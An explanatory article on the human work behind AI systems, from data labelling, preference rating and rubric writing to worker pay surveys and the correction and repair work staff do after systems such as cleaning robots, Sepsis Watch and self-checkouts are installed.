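# Erased human labour in AI systems, and why accounts of AI omit it

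## What does it mean to say that human work is erased from AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on human work as well as on software and chips. People collect and label the examples from which a model learns, rate its answers, fit it into offices and hospitals, correct its mistakes, and keep it usable when the data or equipment change. Many descriptions of AI leave out some or all of this work. Sociologists and historians studied similar omissions much earlier, in accounts of housework, nursing and laboratory work, and AI researchers have adopted much of their vocabulary. A standard reference is *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999), an article by the American sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss, which also appears in a German collection of Star's papers, *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung* (2017).

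An *account* here is any description of an AI system or of work with it, such as a press release, a research paper, a news story or a reply to a survey. *Erasure* happens when an account omits human work that the system needs and that is relevant to the account's claims. Some erasure is deliberate, but it doesn't have to be. An engineer who fills in a questionnaire in a hurry can leave out as much as a marketing department.

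### An invoice reader

Suppose a wholesale company receives 10,000 invoices a month and buys a system to read them. The system takes in a scanned page and returns the supplier, date and total, which go into the company's books. The company writes in its annual report, "Our AI reads 10,000 invoices a month."

Before the system can read anything, the software firm that sells it gathers several thousand old invoices as samples and sends them to a labelling contractor. The contractor's workers draw a box around each total and type in the amount. When two workers disagree, for example about whether the total is the figure before or after tax, a supervisor decides. All of this is *data work*, which means collecting, labelling, rating, writing and checking the data used to train and test a model. The boxes and typed amounts are *annotation*, and the agreed answers become the *ground truth*, the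 labels that everyone afterwards treats as correct.

Engineers at the software firm then train the model, adjusting it until its output matches the ground truth on most of the samples, and test it on invoices they held back. They also decide how confident the model must be before a total is entered in the accounts without a person checking it. A firm that builds on a large developer's general-purpose model can skip much of this work, but other people have already done the labelling and rating for that developer.

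Installing the system takes more people than a reader of the sales brochure would expect. The company's IT staff connect it to the accounting program, the head of accounts rewrites the procedure for approving payments, and somebody in purchasing spends weeks asking small suppliers to stop sending photographs of crumpled invoices. After that, a clerk checks the invoices on which the model's confidence was low. She fixes a total where the model mistook a decimal comma for a thousands separator, and phones the supplier when a page is unreadable. Repairing individual outputs in this way is called *correction*.

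Then a supplier redesigns its invoice, or the office replaces its scanner. An administrator notices that errors are increasing, collects the misread pages and sends them to the software firm, where labelling starts again on a small scale. This recurring work, which keeps a system usable as its surroundings change, is called *maintenance*.

None of these people appears in the company's sentence. Whether that is a fault depends on which of them it needed to mention.

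### The removal test

Human work is *constitutive* if, without it, the system would not do what people say it does. One can test this by asking whether the system would still do those things if the work stopped or had never happened.

If a labeller stops work today, next month's invoices are unaffected, because her labels are already in the model. The test therefore has to cover the case where the work was never done, since without the labels there would have been no model to install. The test also applies to the work rather than to any one worker. If a labeller resigned, a colleague would do her pages, but that doesn't show whether the labelling itself is replaceable.

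Many disputes over erasure are about what a vague verb means. In the clerk's case, the verb is "reads". If she stopped, the model would still produce figures for 10,000 invoices a month, some of them wrong. If "reads" means only "produces figures", her work fails the test. If it means getting the totals right enough to pay from, her work passes, because wrong payments would start going out with the next batch. Most readers of an annual report would presumably take the sentence in the stronger sense. There would be little to argue about if the company had written that its AI drafts the entries and staff correct them.

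The canteen cook seems easy to exclude, because if she stopped working, the clerks would bring sandwiches and the invoices would go through as before. Not everyone would agree. The social critic Ivan Illich, whom Star and Strauss quote, argued that paid work could not exist without the unpaid "shadow work" of industrial societies. By the same reasoning, somebody has to feed the clerks, in the canteen or at home, and that work is as necessary as the typing. The staff of the local power station are an even harder case, because the invoice reader would stop at once without their work.

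Used alone, then, the removal test includes too much. Any fixed cutoff distance from the system would be arbitrary, so it seems better to accept that the power station's work is constitutive and rely on the other half of the definition of erasure, which requires that the omitted work bear on the claim. Leaving out the work that supplies light and lunch changes little in a comparison between the new system and the old way of working, because the clerks who typed in every invoice by hand needed both too. A claim about the system's energy use, however, could not ignore the power station. The boundary therefore depends on the claim, and two people who read an account differently will draw it in different places, which is a real weakness of the definition. A boundary that didn't depend on the claim would be simpler, but almost every sentence ever written about a machine would then count as erasure.

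### Invisible to whom?

Writers on this subject often call the missing work *invisible*. Work is invisible when a particular audience does not see, count or credit it, so the term is vague unless the audience is named. For example, a clerk who makes corrections sees them herself, and so does the colleague at the next desk. Her manager may see some of them, and a shareholder reading the annual report sees none. In *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, Williams and Miceli (2023) take up the researcher Noopur Raval's question of how and for whom the work behind AI is invisible.

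"No work is inherently either visible or invisible," Star and Strauss write, because people infer work from indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, rather than seeing it directly. Which indicators count depends on the setting. In one of their examples, outsiders ask a convent's nuns to pray for the sick, and there is always a waiting list. Nuns too old to scrub floors can still shorten the list, even from bed, and the convent values this as work. An observer from elsewhere might see old women doing nothing. For the invoice reader, the usual indicator would be the number of invoices processed, which is the same whoever fixed the totals.

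The idea came out of arguments about the home. Before the women's movement of the 1970s, as Star and Strauss recall, many people regarded cleaning and bringing up children as acts of love or as a natural role. The British group Wages for Housework campaigned to have them recognised as work with an economic value, and in May 1996 the Canadian census included questions about unpaid work for the first time. Later writers applied the idea beyond housework. *Invisible labor* (2017), on the sociology blog Work in Progress, includes emotional labour and covers call centres that look for staff who "sound right". As the idea expands to work so different from unpaid mothering, it becomes more important to specify which process hides the work.

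Star and Strauss describe three such processes. In one, the worker becomes a "non-person", a term they take from the sociologist Erving Goffman. People see the clean floor but treat the person who cleaned it as absent. Judith Rollins, a Black sociologist who took jobs as a maid for her research, found that one employer and her son talked in front of her as if the room were empty. She also describes an employer who turned the heating down before going out for the day, although the maid was still in the house. Something similar happens in data work. According to Compact's *Ghosts in the Algorithm*, platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, commonly identify workers by random strings of letters and digits instead of names, which can make them seem interchangeable to the clients who hire them.

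In other cases, the worker is visible but the work fades into the background. Nurses are the main example. Hospitals routinely threw out nursing records once a patient had gone home. A group at the University of Iowa, drawing on more than 300 nurses and nursing researchers, began listing and naming what nurses do so that medical records would show it. Star and Strauss call this "disembedding" because it brings the work out of the background, though at some risk of closer surveillance. Similarly, everybody at the invoice company knows the clerk, but they may well describe her mornings with the queue as keeping an eye on the system.

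Work can also go on backstage. The audience sees a performance but not the preparation, such as a musician's hours of practice or a scientist's failed trials. Performers often want the preparation hidden. For example, a software salesman might test forty invoices the night before a demonstration and bring only the thirty that worked.

The abstract lists these three, but in the full article Star and Strauss treat backstage work as a special case of background work and add a situation in which both the worker and the work are invisible. This happens when managers rely on productivity figures compiled far from the workplace, or when buyers see only the finished goods. It may fit AI better than the other three do. A customer who sends a page to a software service and gets a total back never has occasion to see the labellers or their work.

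### Articulation work

Strauss and others gave the name *articulation work* to the coordination that fits other tasks together and gets them back on course when something unexpected happens. The employee who persuades suppliers to send legible files is doing articulation work, as is the clerk who hears that the scanner has jammed and asks a colleague to hold the afternoon's payments. Neither is reading invoices, but the system would have few usable invoices to read without them.

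Articulation work seldom appears on a chart of who does what. Nardi and Engeström (1998) explain in *A Web on the Wind* that people planning a reorganisation or a new technology consider only visible work, because it can be mapped and measured. Star and Strauss describe secretaries who seem to a visiting consultant to be merely chatting. Some of the chat is about their bosses' plans, and it spares the bosses a good deal of friction. A firm that cuts the chatting may realise only later that it was useful.

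Kjeld Schmidt and Carla Simone, researchers on computer-supported work whom Star and Strauss follow here, distinguish cooperative work, in which several people do interdependent tasks, from articulation work, which manages the consequences of dividing those tasks among them. Articulation work can itself need coordinating, and so can that coordination, with no natural end. When a company gives one task to a machine, it creates new connections between that task and the ones around it, and somebody has to manage them. How much work this takes is an empirical question, and a hard one, because articulation work leaves no separate product to count.

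### Four kinds of omission

The word "invisible" also conflates several reasons why work may be missing from an account, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Sometimes the person giving the account does not know about the work. Whoever drafted the company's annual report may never have heard of the labelling contractor. Even the people who do the work can be unaware of it. Williams and Miceli give the example of reCAPTCHA, the test that asks website visitors to prove they are not robots. The answers have helped to train AI, and most visitors had no idea they were contributing to anything.

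In other cases, people see the work but give no credit for it. Shapin (1989), in *The Invisible Technician*, wrote about the paid assistants who worked the apparatus in the laboratory of Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century natural philosopher. Boyle almost certainly saw them pumping the air out of his glass vessels, but his published reports seldom name them. Bangham and Kaplan (2016), in *Invisibility and Labour in the Human Sciences*, take invisibility in Shapin's sense to mean a lack of recognition or credit.

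Deliberate hiding requires somebody who knows about the work and wants others not to know. Williams and Miceli report research on workers in Madagascar who watch security-camera footage day and night and flag anything odd, for a product sold as AI-powered smart cameras. Workers can also hide their own work. Bangham and Kaplan cite Caitlin Wylie's study of a palaeontology laboratory, where technicians used certain forms of invisibility to keep their power and autonomy. An invoice clerk who has found a quick way to clear her queue might keep it to herself for the same reason.

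The remaining kind of omission is harmless because the missing work has no bearing on the claim, and every description leaves out nearly everything. The cook's work is one example, and so is the labellers' work if the company claims only that the system takes four seconds a page. Only the other three kinds can be erasure, and they are whenever the missing work is constitutive and bears on the claim. Irrelevance is also the easiest excuse to offer afterwards, so it needs checking against what the account led its readers to believe.

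The company's sentence about its 10,000 invoices would be the same in all four cases. A reader can tell the cases apart only by finding out who wrote the sentence, what they knew about the labellers and the clerk, and what they wanted shareholders to conclude.

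## What human work goes into an AI model before it is released?

The invoice reader needed people to draw boxes around totals. A chatbot, or an *agent* that carries out a task over many steps using software tools, needs many more kinds of data work, and most of the people who do it see only their own part of it. Developers usually buy the work through data companies. At one of these, Mercor in San Francisco, managers refer to the buyer only as "the client". Workers who learn the client's identity are not allowed to tell even their colleagues, according to Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a magazine investigation based on interviews with more than 30 data workers.

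### Collecting, labelling and checking

Much of the text that goes into a language model comes from web pages, books and other existing collections. The authors' writing passes the removal test, though they wrote for other readers and nobody hired them to build an AI. Moderators at social media companies have already removed violent and hateful posts from some of this text before it reaches developers. For that reason, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States by the Alphabet Workers Union-Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, includes moderators.

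When the material a developer wants doesn't exist, people make it. An aspiring screenwriter told Dzieza that he had to record himself asking a chatbot for a fitness plan while pots and pans clanged in the kitchen. Such recordings presumably help voice assistants work in noisy kitchens.

Somebody then has to write guidelines that define the labels. A company that wants to detect toxic comments, for example, must decide whether to count an insult between friends, or a comment that quotes an insult to complain about it. The model learns the distinctions in the guidelines, so one sentence in them can affect more of its later decisions than a month of labelling. Instructions also change during the work. Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied two annotation centres in India, where they sat in on regular briefings about clients' new instructions and priorities.

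The labels pair each example with the answer the developer wants. Annotators in the Indian centres drew outlines around buildings for a mapping company, checked whether software had recognised road signs, and decided whether two online listings were for the same product. A former tutor, whose employer had replaced him with a chatbot, told Dzieza that he listened to conversations at a tenth of normal speed and marked, to the millisecond, when each person started and stopped talking. He assumed, but didn't know, that he was teaching a model to take turns in conversation.

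Senior annotators check the labels and change the ones they think are wrong. This makes the data more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, since a checker with the same guidelines and the same blurry video can be wrong too. When several people label the same example and disagree, a supervisor can decide, as in the invoice example, or the developer can use the majority's label.

### Three thousand judgements, one thousand labels

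Majority voting is cheap, but it can discard much of the annotators' judgement. Suppose three annotators label the same 1,000 comments as toxic or not toxic, and each independently marks any given comment toxic with probability 0.8. All three choose "toxic" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 and "not toxic" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. They therefore agree on about 520 comments and disagree on about 480. With three people and two options, every disagreement is two against one, so a vote always settles it.

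| How the three annotators vote | Expected number of comments | Label in the released file |
|---|---|---|
| All three toxic | 512 | Toxic |
| Two toxic, one not toxic | 384 | Toxic |
| One toxic, two not toxic | 96 | Not toxic |
| All three not toxic | 8 | Not toxic |

The released file contains 1,000 labels in place of 3,000 judgements. About 896 of the labels are "toxic", although each annotator chose "toxic" only about 800 times. On 480 comments, one annotator disagreed with the other two, but the file doesn't show which comments those were. Three annotators who agreed about everything could have produced the same file. A researcher who later trains a model on it can truthfully report 1,000 labelled comments without mentioning that the annotators disagreed.

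Whether dropping the minority votes loses anything of value depends on why the annotators disagreed. If every comment really is toxic, and annotators miss this one time in five because they are tired or click the wrong button, the majority is right 89.6% of the time and a single annotator only 80%. Dropping the minority votes then improves the data. But the comments might be borderline, such as jokes that some readers find funny and others find threatening. The split vote was then information about the comment, and without it the model learns to classify such comments with more certainty than the annotators had. Nobody can tell from the file alone which case applies.

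The example exaggerates by treating every comment as equally doubtful. If 800 comments were obvious insults and 200 were obviously friendly, each annotator would still mark 80% as toxic, but they would never disagree. Real collections presumably fall between these two cases. A developer who wants to keep a record of the disagreement can publish all three judgements for each comment, though this makes the file longer.

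### Teaching a model what a good answer is

A language model that has only learned to continue text doesn't reliably answer questions. Dzieza recounts that data companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI hired thousands of people to help turn such a model into ChatGPT by writing examples of helpful replies and grading the model's own. Graders often compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers train a separate model to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot towards answers that the predictor scores highly. This process, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, gives the chatbot much of its tone and helpfulness.

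Raters can also prefer an answer that merely sounds right. By about the start of 2025, people in the industry worried that this training produced chatbots that seemed clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Developers began to pay specialists for more exact guidance, such as a *rubric*, a checklist of what a good answer must contain. A rubric for a memo on whether to buy a company might award points for the right price and for mentioning an unsettled lawsuit, and deduct them for an invented contract clause.

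Some workers in Dzieza's article write rubrics, and others grade them. Others write the ideal answer, which the industry calls a "golden output", or write out each step of their reasoning as if they were a chatbot thinking to itself, so that the model has a pattern to follow on similar tasks. Buyers sometimes want rubrics only for requests that their model can't yet handle, so workers also have to find such requests. One retail expert spent hours asking models for dashboards to manage a shop's stock, trying to find a request they would fail.

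AI agents need simulated workplaces to practise in, and people build them. In projects that Mercor calls world-building, groups of lawyers, bankers or teachers receive email accounts, calendars and chat apps and role-play as a team in their own profession. They might play the staff of a mining company that is considering entering the data-centre business, and write a hundred or more documents in the process. One worker recalled several 16-hour days on such work. Another team then sets tasks inside the imaginary company, finds some that the model fails, and writes rubrics and ideal answers for them. The agent can then practise searching files and reconciling meeting notes, and it receives a score for each attempt.

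In adversarial testing, or *red-teaming*, people try to make the model misbehave, for example with provocative prompts that might draw out false, biased or abusive answers. AWU-CWA and TechEquity list this among the jobs data workers do before and after a system's release. Developers use the failures to work out what to fix, and can turn them into further training examples.

Robots need demonstrations of movement, because the web has plenty of text about folding shirts but hardly any record of the forces and joint angles involved. A worker can steer a robot's arms by remote control, or do the chore while wearing cameras and sensors. The recording pairs the camera images with the movement that followed, and the model learns to produce similar movements in similar scenes. Recordings of a worker dropping a shirt's collar and picking it up again are also useful, because the robot will drop things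 too and have to pick them up.

### Working to a count

Chandhiramowuli and colleagues studied the daily work of annotators at the two Indian centres, which employed young graduates in smaller cities and towns. One researcher made four week-long visits between June and August 2022. She observed eight teams for 160 hours in all and talked with 30 annotators, 8 team leads and 7 managers. The study also includes nine longer interviews with senior staff.

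On most projects at the centres, annotators entered their output in a tracker every hour, and team leads would announce that only people who had completed 25 events could leave for lunch. Where tasks arrived unevenly, managers measured the average time per task instead. Annotators received a performance mark from 1 to 4, based on their speed, their accuracy and a "goodwill" score for things like helping teammates and not taking unplanned leave.

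Clients strongly influenced the hourly targets. A team would try out a new batch, work out how many tasks a person could do in an hour, and propose that figure for approval. On one mapping project the team arrived at 50 tasks an hour, but the client wanted 60 to 70. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues write that "there were no numbers to render each hour's toll on the next," and an hour's trial can't show how tired somebody will be after several weeks of the same task.

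Annotators for an automated checkout system judged from video whether, for example, a shopper was picking up an apple or putting it back. The developer used their verdicts both to correct bills and to train the model. The verdicts were counted as if one person had produced each, and the records had no way to credit several people. But annotators kept tilting their screens towards a neighbour to ask what a shopper was doing. On one occasion, three or four annotators worked together on the shopping of an adult with three children, who raced between the aisles collecting things that the adult kept rejecting. Each annotator followed the video of one child, and then they decided together whether the bill was right.

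Doubt was even harder to record than disagreement. Whenever a checker changed a verdict, the original annotator got an error on her record. So when an annotator called Teju and her colleagues couldn't work out whether a product was a film or a video game, one of them advised her to skip it rather than risk the team's accuracy rate. The disagreement over the 1,000 comments at least existed until the vote removed it, but Teju had a reason not to give a judgement at all. Hard cases like hers are often the ones from which a model could learn most.

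Both centres were affiliated with a single company, which gave the researchers access and heard their findings, so the centres may not be typical. The fieldwork also predates most of the specialist work in rubrics and simulated offices. The study's strength is that a researcher sat beside the annotators and saw things that managers' records would have missed, such as the tilted screens.

### Pay and credit

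Lack of credit directly harms freelancers, because they need past work to show to the next client. In *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) studied people in Bangladesh who find jobs through online platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr. They did eight months of fieldwork in three periods between May 2024 and August 2025. They watched 18 training sessions, almost 60 hours in all, and interviewed 34 people, 28 of them men.

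The word *ghostcrafting* is meant to convey that workers who get no credit for AI also have to improvise the means of building it. Participants rented computers in internet cafés, copied the profiles of successful sellers, and followed tutorials in Chinese or Russian by imitating what they saw on the screen. Nine said that clients had offered them extra money to remain anonymous, which means those clients knew who had done the work. Six had been pressured to sign non-disclosure agreements, and eight had been threatened with legal action for putting finished jobs in their portfolios.

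Some workers also hid their identity or methods. One used a friend's identity to pose as an American and earned far more than he could have with a Bangladeshi profile. Another ran recordings through YouTube's automatic captioning and tidied up the result, which cut a transcription job from two or three hours to 20 or 30 minutes. Her clients received what looked like a human transcript. Attributing all of that work to human labour would overstate the human contribution, which accounts of AI usually understate.

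The evidence on pay in Rahman and Sultana is anecdotal. One participant complained that foreign clients expect a $50 job for $10. Another, whose work includes annotation, also works part-time at a fuel station for about $90 a month. Only 15 of the 34 participants did data annotation, and many designed graphics or built websites, which may have nothing to do with AI. The study is therefore better evidence about Bangladeshi freelancers than about the AI supply chain.

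Pay figures for the United States are firmer. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers at 28 vendors between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of the workers (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). The median wage was $15 an hour and the median paid week was 29 hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. The median hourly wage was $14.60 for part-time employees, $21 for full-time employees and $20.50 for independent contractors, who have no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance.

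The hourly wage leaves out much unpaid time. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for periods without tasks. A worker with the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour. In addition, 53% received no pay for the tests they took to qualify for jobs.

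TechEquity and AWU-CWA posted their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* on social media and circulated it through workers' networks, so the sample was far from random. The survey's introduction lists support for organisations "working to build worker power" as one of its aims, and people with a grievance were probably more willing to spend ten minutes on it. The published figures also have small inconsistencies. For example, the share of independent contractors is 19% in one place and 23% in another. The survey is good evidence that such conditions exist at American vendors, but weak evidence of how common they are.

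Pay can fall much lower elsewhere. Williams and Miceli put it at less than $2 an hour for workers in Asia, Latin America and Africa who generate and label training data. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, found that 20 of the 30 vendors it linked to big technology companies are headquartered in the United States, but that much of the labour takes place in poorer countries.

### The workforce in 2026

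By 2026 data companies were also competing for highly educated people. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* describes lawyers, doctors and PhDs who grade models' answers. Advertisements have also sought chefs, police sergeants, wildlife-conservation scientists and experts in the humour of North American teenagers. Many recruits have little choice. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) mentions professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and new graduates with advanced degrees, as well as people with full-time jobs who do the work in their spare time.

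Advertised pay varies widely. Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*, found hourly rates at Mercor from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. *The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, rates ranged from $24 at one platform to $300 at another.

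An advertised rate does not guarantee what a worker will earn, however. Dzieza interviewed a graphic designer who was tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, on a Mercor project with about 5,000 workers. Mercor ended the project early and invited the workers to join a new one called Nova, which was the same job at $16 an hour.

A degree does not guarantee the better-paid work either. A research team in Europe distributed a short survey as a paid task on several platforms, and more than 5,000 people completed it. According to WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*, many were highly educated, often migrants or people caring for relatives, who have trouble getting ordinary jobs.

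AWU-CWA and TechEquity think the companies behind the large general-purpose models probably rely on tens of thousands of data workers, but add that public data don't allow an exact figure. The totals in circulation measure different things. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 graduates, but such a total could include anyone who ever signed up. Adding the totals together could count someone registered with three platforms three times and miss an annotator at an outsourcing centre in India. Some researchers have instead asked African data workers to help map the industry.

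Sources give Mercor's figure of 30,000 at least three meanings. Angelo gives it as the number of contractors the company hired in 2025. In Dzieza's article, it is the number of professionals who work on the platform each week, and in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), it is the number the company pays every day. These could all be true if hardly anyone left the company, but thousands of Mercor's contractors have lost a project overnight.

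Pay figures offer a partial check on the size of Mercor's workforce. The Star reports that Mercor pays contractors more than $4 million a day, and Angelo quotes an average rate of $86 an hour from the company's website. At that rate, $4 million buys about 46,500 hours of work a day, or roughly an hour and a half for each of 30,000 people. Over a week, that is full-time work for about 8,100 people. But if the true average were closer to the $21 an hour of the Instagram project, the same daily spending would cover a forty-hour week for all 30,000. Even for this one company, an estimate of the workforce in full-time jobs depends on an average rate that outsiders can't verify.

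### Can models take over the data work?

One could object that this human work is temporary. Models can write training examples, which developers call *synthetic data*, and grade other models' answers, which they call *AI feedback*. In programming and much of mathematics, a computer can check the result without human judgment. A model can make thousands of attempts at writing a piece of code, for example, and learn from the ones that pass the tests. If machines can both write and grade the examples, people seem to have little left to do.

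Much of the objection is right. In Dzieza's account, automatic checks made models competent at software when training on human grades seemed to be reaching its limits. Some simpler jobs have also gone. Business Insider reported in late 2025 that Scale AI had cut a team of contractors who did "generalist" work, and that Elon Musk's xAI had eliminated more than 500 data labellers. A freelancer in Bangladesh told Rahman and Sultana that clients were turning to automated tools. But none of this shows that synthetic data replaced the labellers, and xAI was shifting towards better-paid human specialists.

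Spending on specialist workers has grown. According to Angelo, Mercor paid its contractors about $2 million a day in January 2026 and more than $4 million a day by August. Hornstein and Weinberg report that Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, increased its annualised revenue from AI training from $550 million to nearly $1 billion. These two companies may be taking business from their rivals, so the figures don't prove that the whole industry is growing, but they are evidence against the idea that the labour is already obsolete.

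No program can determine by itself whether most professional work, such as a financial analysis, is good, so AI companies pay people to write down what "good" means. Suppose a lawyer spends five hours writing a rubric for reviewing leases, and a model uses it to grade 10,000 attempts. Lawyers grading those attempts by hand, at ten minutes each, would need almost 1,700 hours. AI feedback replaces nearly all of that time, but the lawyer's five hours remain, and they pass the removal test if the model would have graded badly without them. The human work behind each graded answer can therefore shrink to seconds while the total amount of human work increases.

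A model could probably write many of these rubrics too, so some buyers ask people only for tasks that their models still fail. As the models improve, the paid work moves to harder tasks. It is unclear how long this can continue. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 52% of respondents believed that they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed that they were training it to replace their own. Even if models replaced people completely, they would replace them only in future work. A model that writes synthetic data today learned to do so partly from people's answers and rankings, and the removal test covers that past work.

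Defenders of human data also point to *model collapse*, the gradual decline of models that learn from AI-generated data. Companies that sell human data benefit from this argument, which is easy to overstate. The decline is worst when each new model learns only from the unfiltered output of the last one. Developers can avoid much of it by keeping the original data and discarding bad examples. They can therefore still use synthetic data, but they need to check it, and people do part of that work.

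Some of the data sold as human is partly synthetic, because some workers use AI even though data companies forbid it. When Mercor cut the retail expert's target from eight hours per task to three and a half, she turned off the software that monitored her computer and asked chatbots how to write a request that the client's model couldn't answer. She then asked another chatbot whether the request sounded like AI and, if so, to make it sound more human.

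## What human work keeps an AI system useful after it is installed?

Most of the data workers who helped build an AI product have moved on to other projects by the time an airport or a hospital installs it. Somebody there then has to adapt it to the site, watch it, correct it and maintain it. In *AI in context*, a report on farms and grocery shops, Mateescu and Elish prefer "integration" to "deployment" because the process is seldom as smooth as "deployment" suggests. For example, crop-management software is of little use to a farmer until somebody has put the farm's data into a form the software can read.

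### Patchwork

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Patchwork*, observed and interviewed people at two American workplaces, an airport with floor-cleaning robots and a recycling plant with sorting robots. Frontline staff at both were continually calibrating, troubleshooting and repairing the machines. Fox and colleagues call this work "patchwork", meaning the human labour in the gap between what an AI system is supposed to do and what it does.

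In *Stories from the Frontline*, a companion paper from the same project, Kang and Fox (2022) describe 20 months of fieldwork at the airport, where they shadowed managers and interviewed administrators and the robot company's engineers. They realised they had heard very little from the cleaners, so they added two half-hour workshops with 16 of them and followed two employees for half a day each. For the same project, a bilingual doctoral student visited the recycling plant every week to talk to the sorters, most of whom spoke Spanish, according to UT Austin's *Inside Recycling Facilities and the Robots That "Run" Them*.

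*Compensating patchwork* means doing the machine's job when it fails. At the recycling plant, a sorter stood beside the robots' metal cage nearly all the time, collecting the valuable plastic the robots dropped or missed. The airport's robots often spilled water when they stopped abruptly. Because a wet floor can lead to an injury and a lawsuit, a cleaner had to leave whatever she was doing and mop up the water.

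*Observation patchwork* means watching for breakdowns. The sorters checked on their robots every ten minutes while doing their own sorting. At the airport, one cleaner complained that he couldn't tend the robots all the time because he wasn't wearing roller skates. Spektor, Rodriguez and colleagues (2021), who also worked at both sites, write that the airport had assigned an employee to follow the robots, restart them and mop up after them. But the cleaners in Kang and Fox's workshops were still asking for somebody to do that job. The arrangement may have changed or covered only one shift.

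*Collaborative patchwork* means adapting the surroundings, and sometimes the machine, so that they fit together. Workers at the recycling plant sorted waste by hand before it reached the robots, and built their own tools to free material stuck in the conveyor belts. The airport's robots followed a mapped route that a new sign could block. To keep a robot moving, staff sometimes emptied its water tank and took off its scrubbers. The robot could still disinfect the floor with ultraviolet light, but it no longer picked up dirt. To passengers, it still looked like a cleaning robot at work.

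It is much less clear how much time all this took. One cleaner said the robots added ten minutes to her routine. That is about 2% of an eight-hour shift if she meant ten minutes per shift, or about 8% if she meant ten minutes for each of her four rounds. The recycling plant ran an average of one extra day a month to make up for problems with its machines, which would be about 5% of a 21-day month. But those machines included conveyor belts, fans and magnets as well as robots.

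The airport was also an unusual place to measure the burden. It had furloughed most of its 79 cleaners early in the pandemic, and the staff who returned were covering for missing colleagues as well as for robots. The robot company had supplied the four robots for free and was using the airport to test early software. The study is good evidence that these kinds of work exist, but it doesn't show how much of each a typical buyer should expect. Views differed even within the airport, where some managers spoke of "augmenting existing work" while cleaners thought the daytime robots were "just for show".

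### Passing on the warning

The work of keeping an AI system useful at Duke University Hospital was social. In November 2018 the hospital's emergency department began using Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model that scores patients every hour for their risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *Repairing Innovation*, a report by Elish and Watkins for the research institute Data & Society, studied how the staff made the model part of their work.

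A score on a tablet helps a patient only after a doctor confirms the diagnosis and starts treatment. The emergency doctors had no time to monitor another app, so the project team gave the job to the rapid response nurses, who already watched patients for signs of decline. When the app flagged someone as high risk, a nurse had to phone the doctor in charge, often a stranger elsewhere in the hospital, and raise a possible diagnosis. *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (Hao, 2023) reports that one nurse remembered thinking "Are you kidding me?", because the calls reversed the usual chain of command.

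Some doctors were busy with broken bones and other emergencies and found the calls a nuisance. Not all of them believed that Duke had a problem with sepsis. When they asked why the model had flagged a patient, the nurses' co-leader Dina Sarro had no good answer because the warning came from an algorithm, she explained in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. The head nurses held pizza parties to win over their own colleagues. The nurses also used their knowledge of the doctors' schedules to group several high-risk patients into a single daily call at a quiet time. Elish and Watkins call this *repair work* because it mended working relationships that the new tool had disrupted.

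The Duke Institute for Health Innovation trained the model to predict sepsis within 12 hours, so the single daily call may have delivered some warnings late unless the nurses made exceptions for urgent patients.

The model would have produced the same scores if the nurses had never made these calls. The claim that Sepsis Watch saves lives depends on their work, even though the claim that it identifies patients at risk does not. Hao reports a dramatic fall in deaths from sepsis, but the evidence after two years was anecdotal and came from the hospital's own managers and clinicians. Even a firm figure for the fall in deaths would not separate the model's contribution from the effect of having nurses phone doctors about sepsis every day. Duke's own clinicians led the project and built the tool for this one department, so a hospital that bought a ready-made product would probably have more to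 repair.

Bank employees do similar work. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people about AI systems in their jobs. Five worked in banks where software approved or refused loans, and they had to explain these decisions to customers although they hadn't made them. The six doctors in the study used AI that only made suggestions, which they had to verify before acting.

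### Work moved to the customer

Some of the work goes to people who are not on the payroll. At a self-checkout, the customer does the scanning and bagging that a cashier used to do. Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2025) argue in *Pseudo-Automation* that such machines mostly shift the cashier's tasks to an unpaid and untrained person rather than automate them. Self-checkout doesn't always involve AI. The usual machine has a barcode scanner, a touch screen and a scale that checks the weight of bagged items, though some newer ones use cameras and image recognition. The comparison is still useful because American shops have had these machines since the 1990s, long enough to get used to them.

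Moradi and colleagues interviewed 22 current and former cashiers in 15 states, each with at least a year's experience of self-checkout. They found the first ten through a workers' rights organisation and an online forum called "retailhell". Since these people might have been unusually hostile to the machines, the researchers recruited another 12 through a Facebook advertisement, who gave much the same accounts.

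Self-checkout changed the cashiers' job. At an ordinary till they served one customer at a time and followed a routine. At self-checkout they watched several customers at once, and nearly every conversation began with a problem, such as a mistaken scan, a bottle of wine that required proof of age, or a scale that stopped the sale because someone had moved a bag. They also had to watch for theft. Customers with a few items used the machines, which left the large orders to the staffed tills. One woman described ringing up and bagging orders of about 400 items.

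Catching customers' mistakes, whether accidental or deliberate, put cashiers in conflict with them. Some cashiers blamed the machine to avoid arguments. Others disguised their surveillance as very attentive service, which Moradi and colleagues call "hyperservicing". The machine's manual probably wouldn't mention either technique, but without them a shop would presumably have more arguments at the exit.

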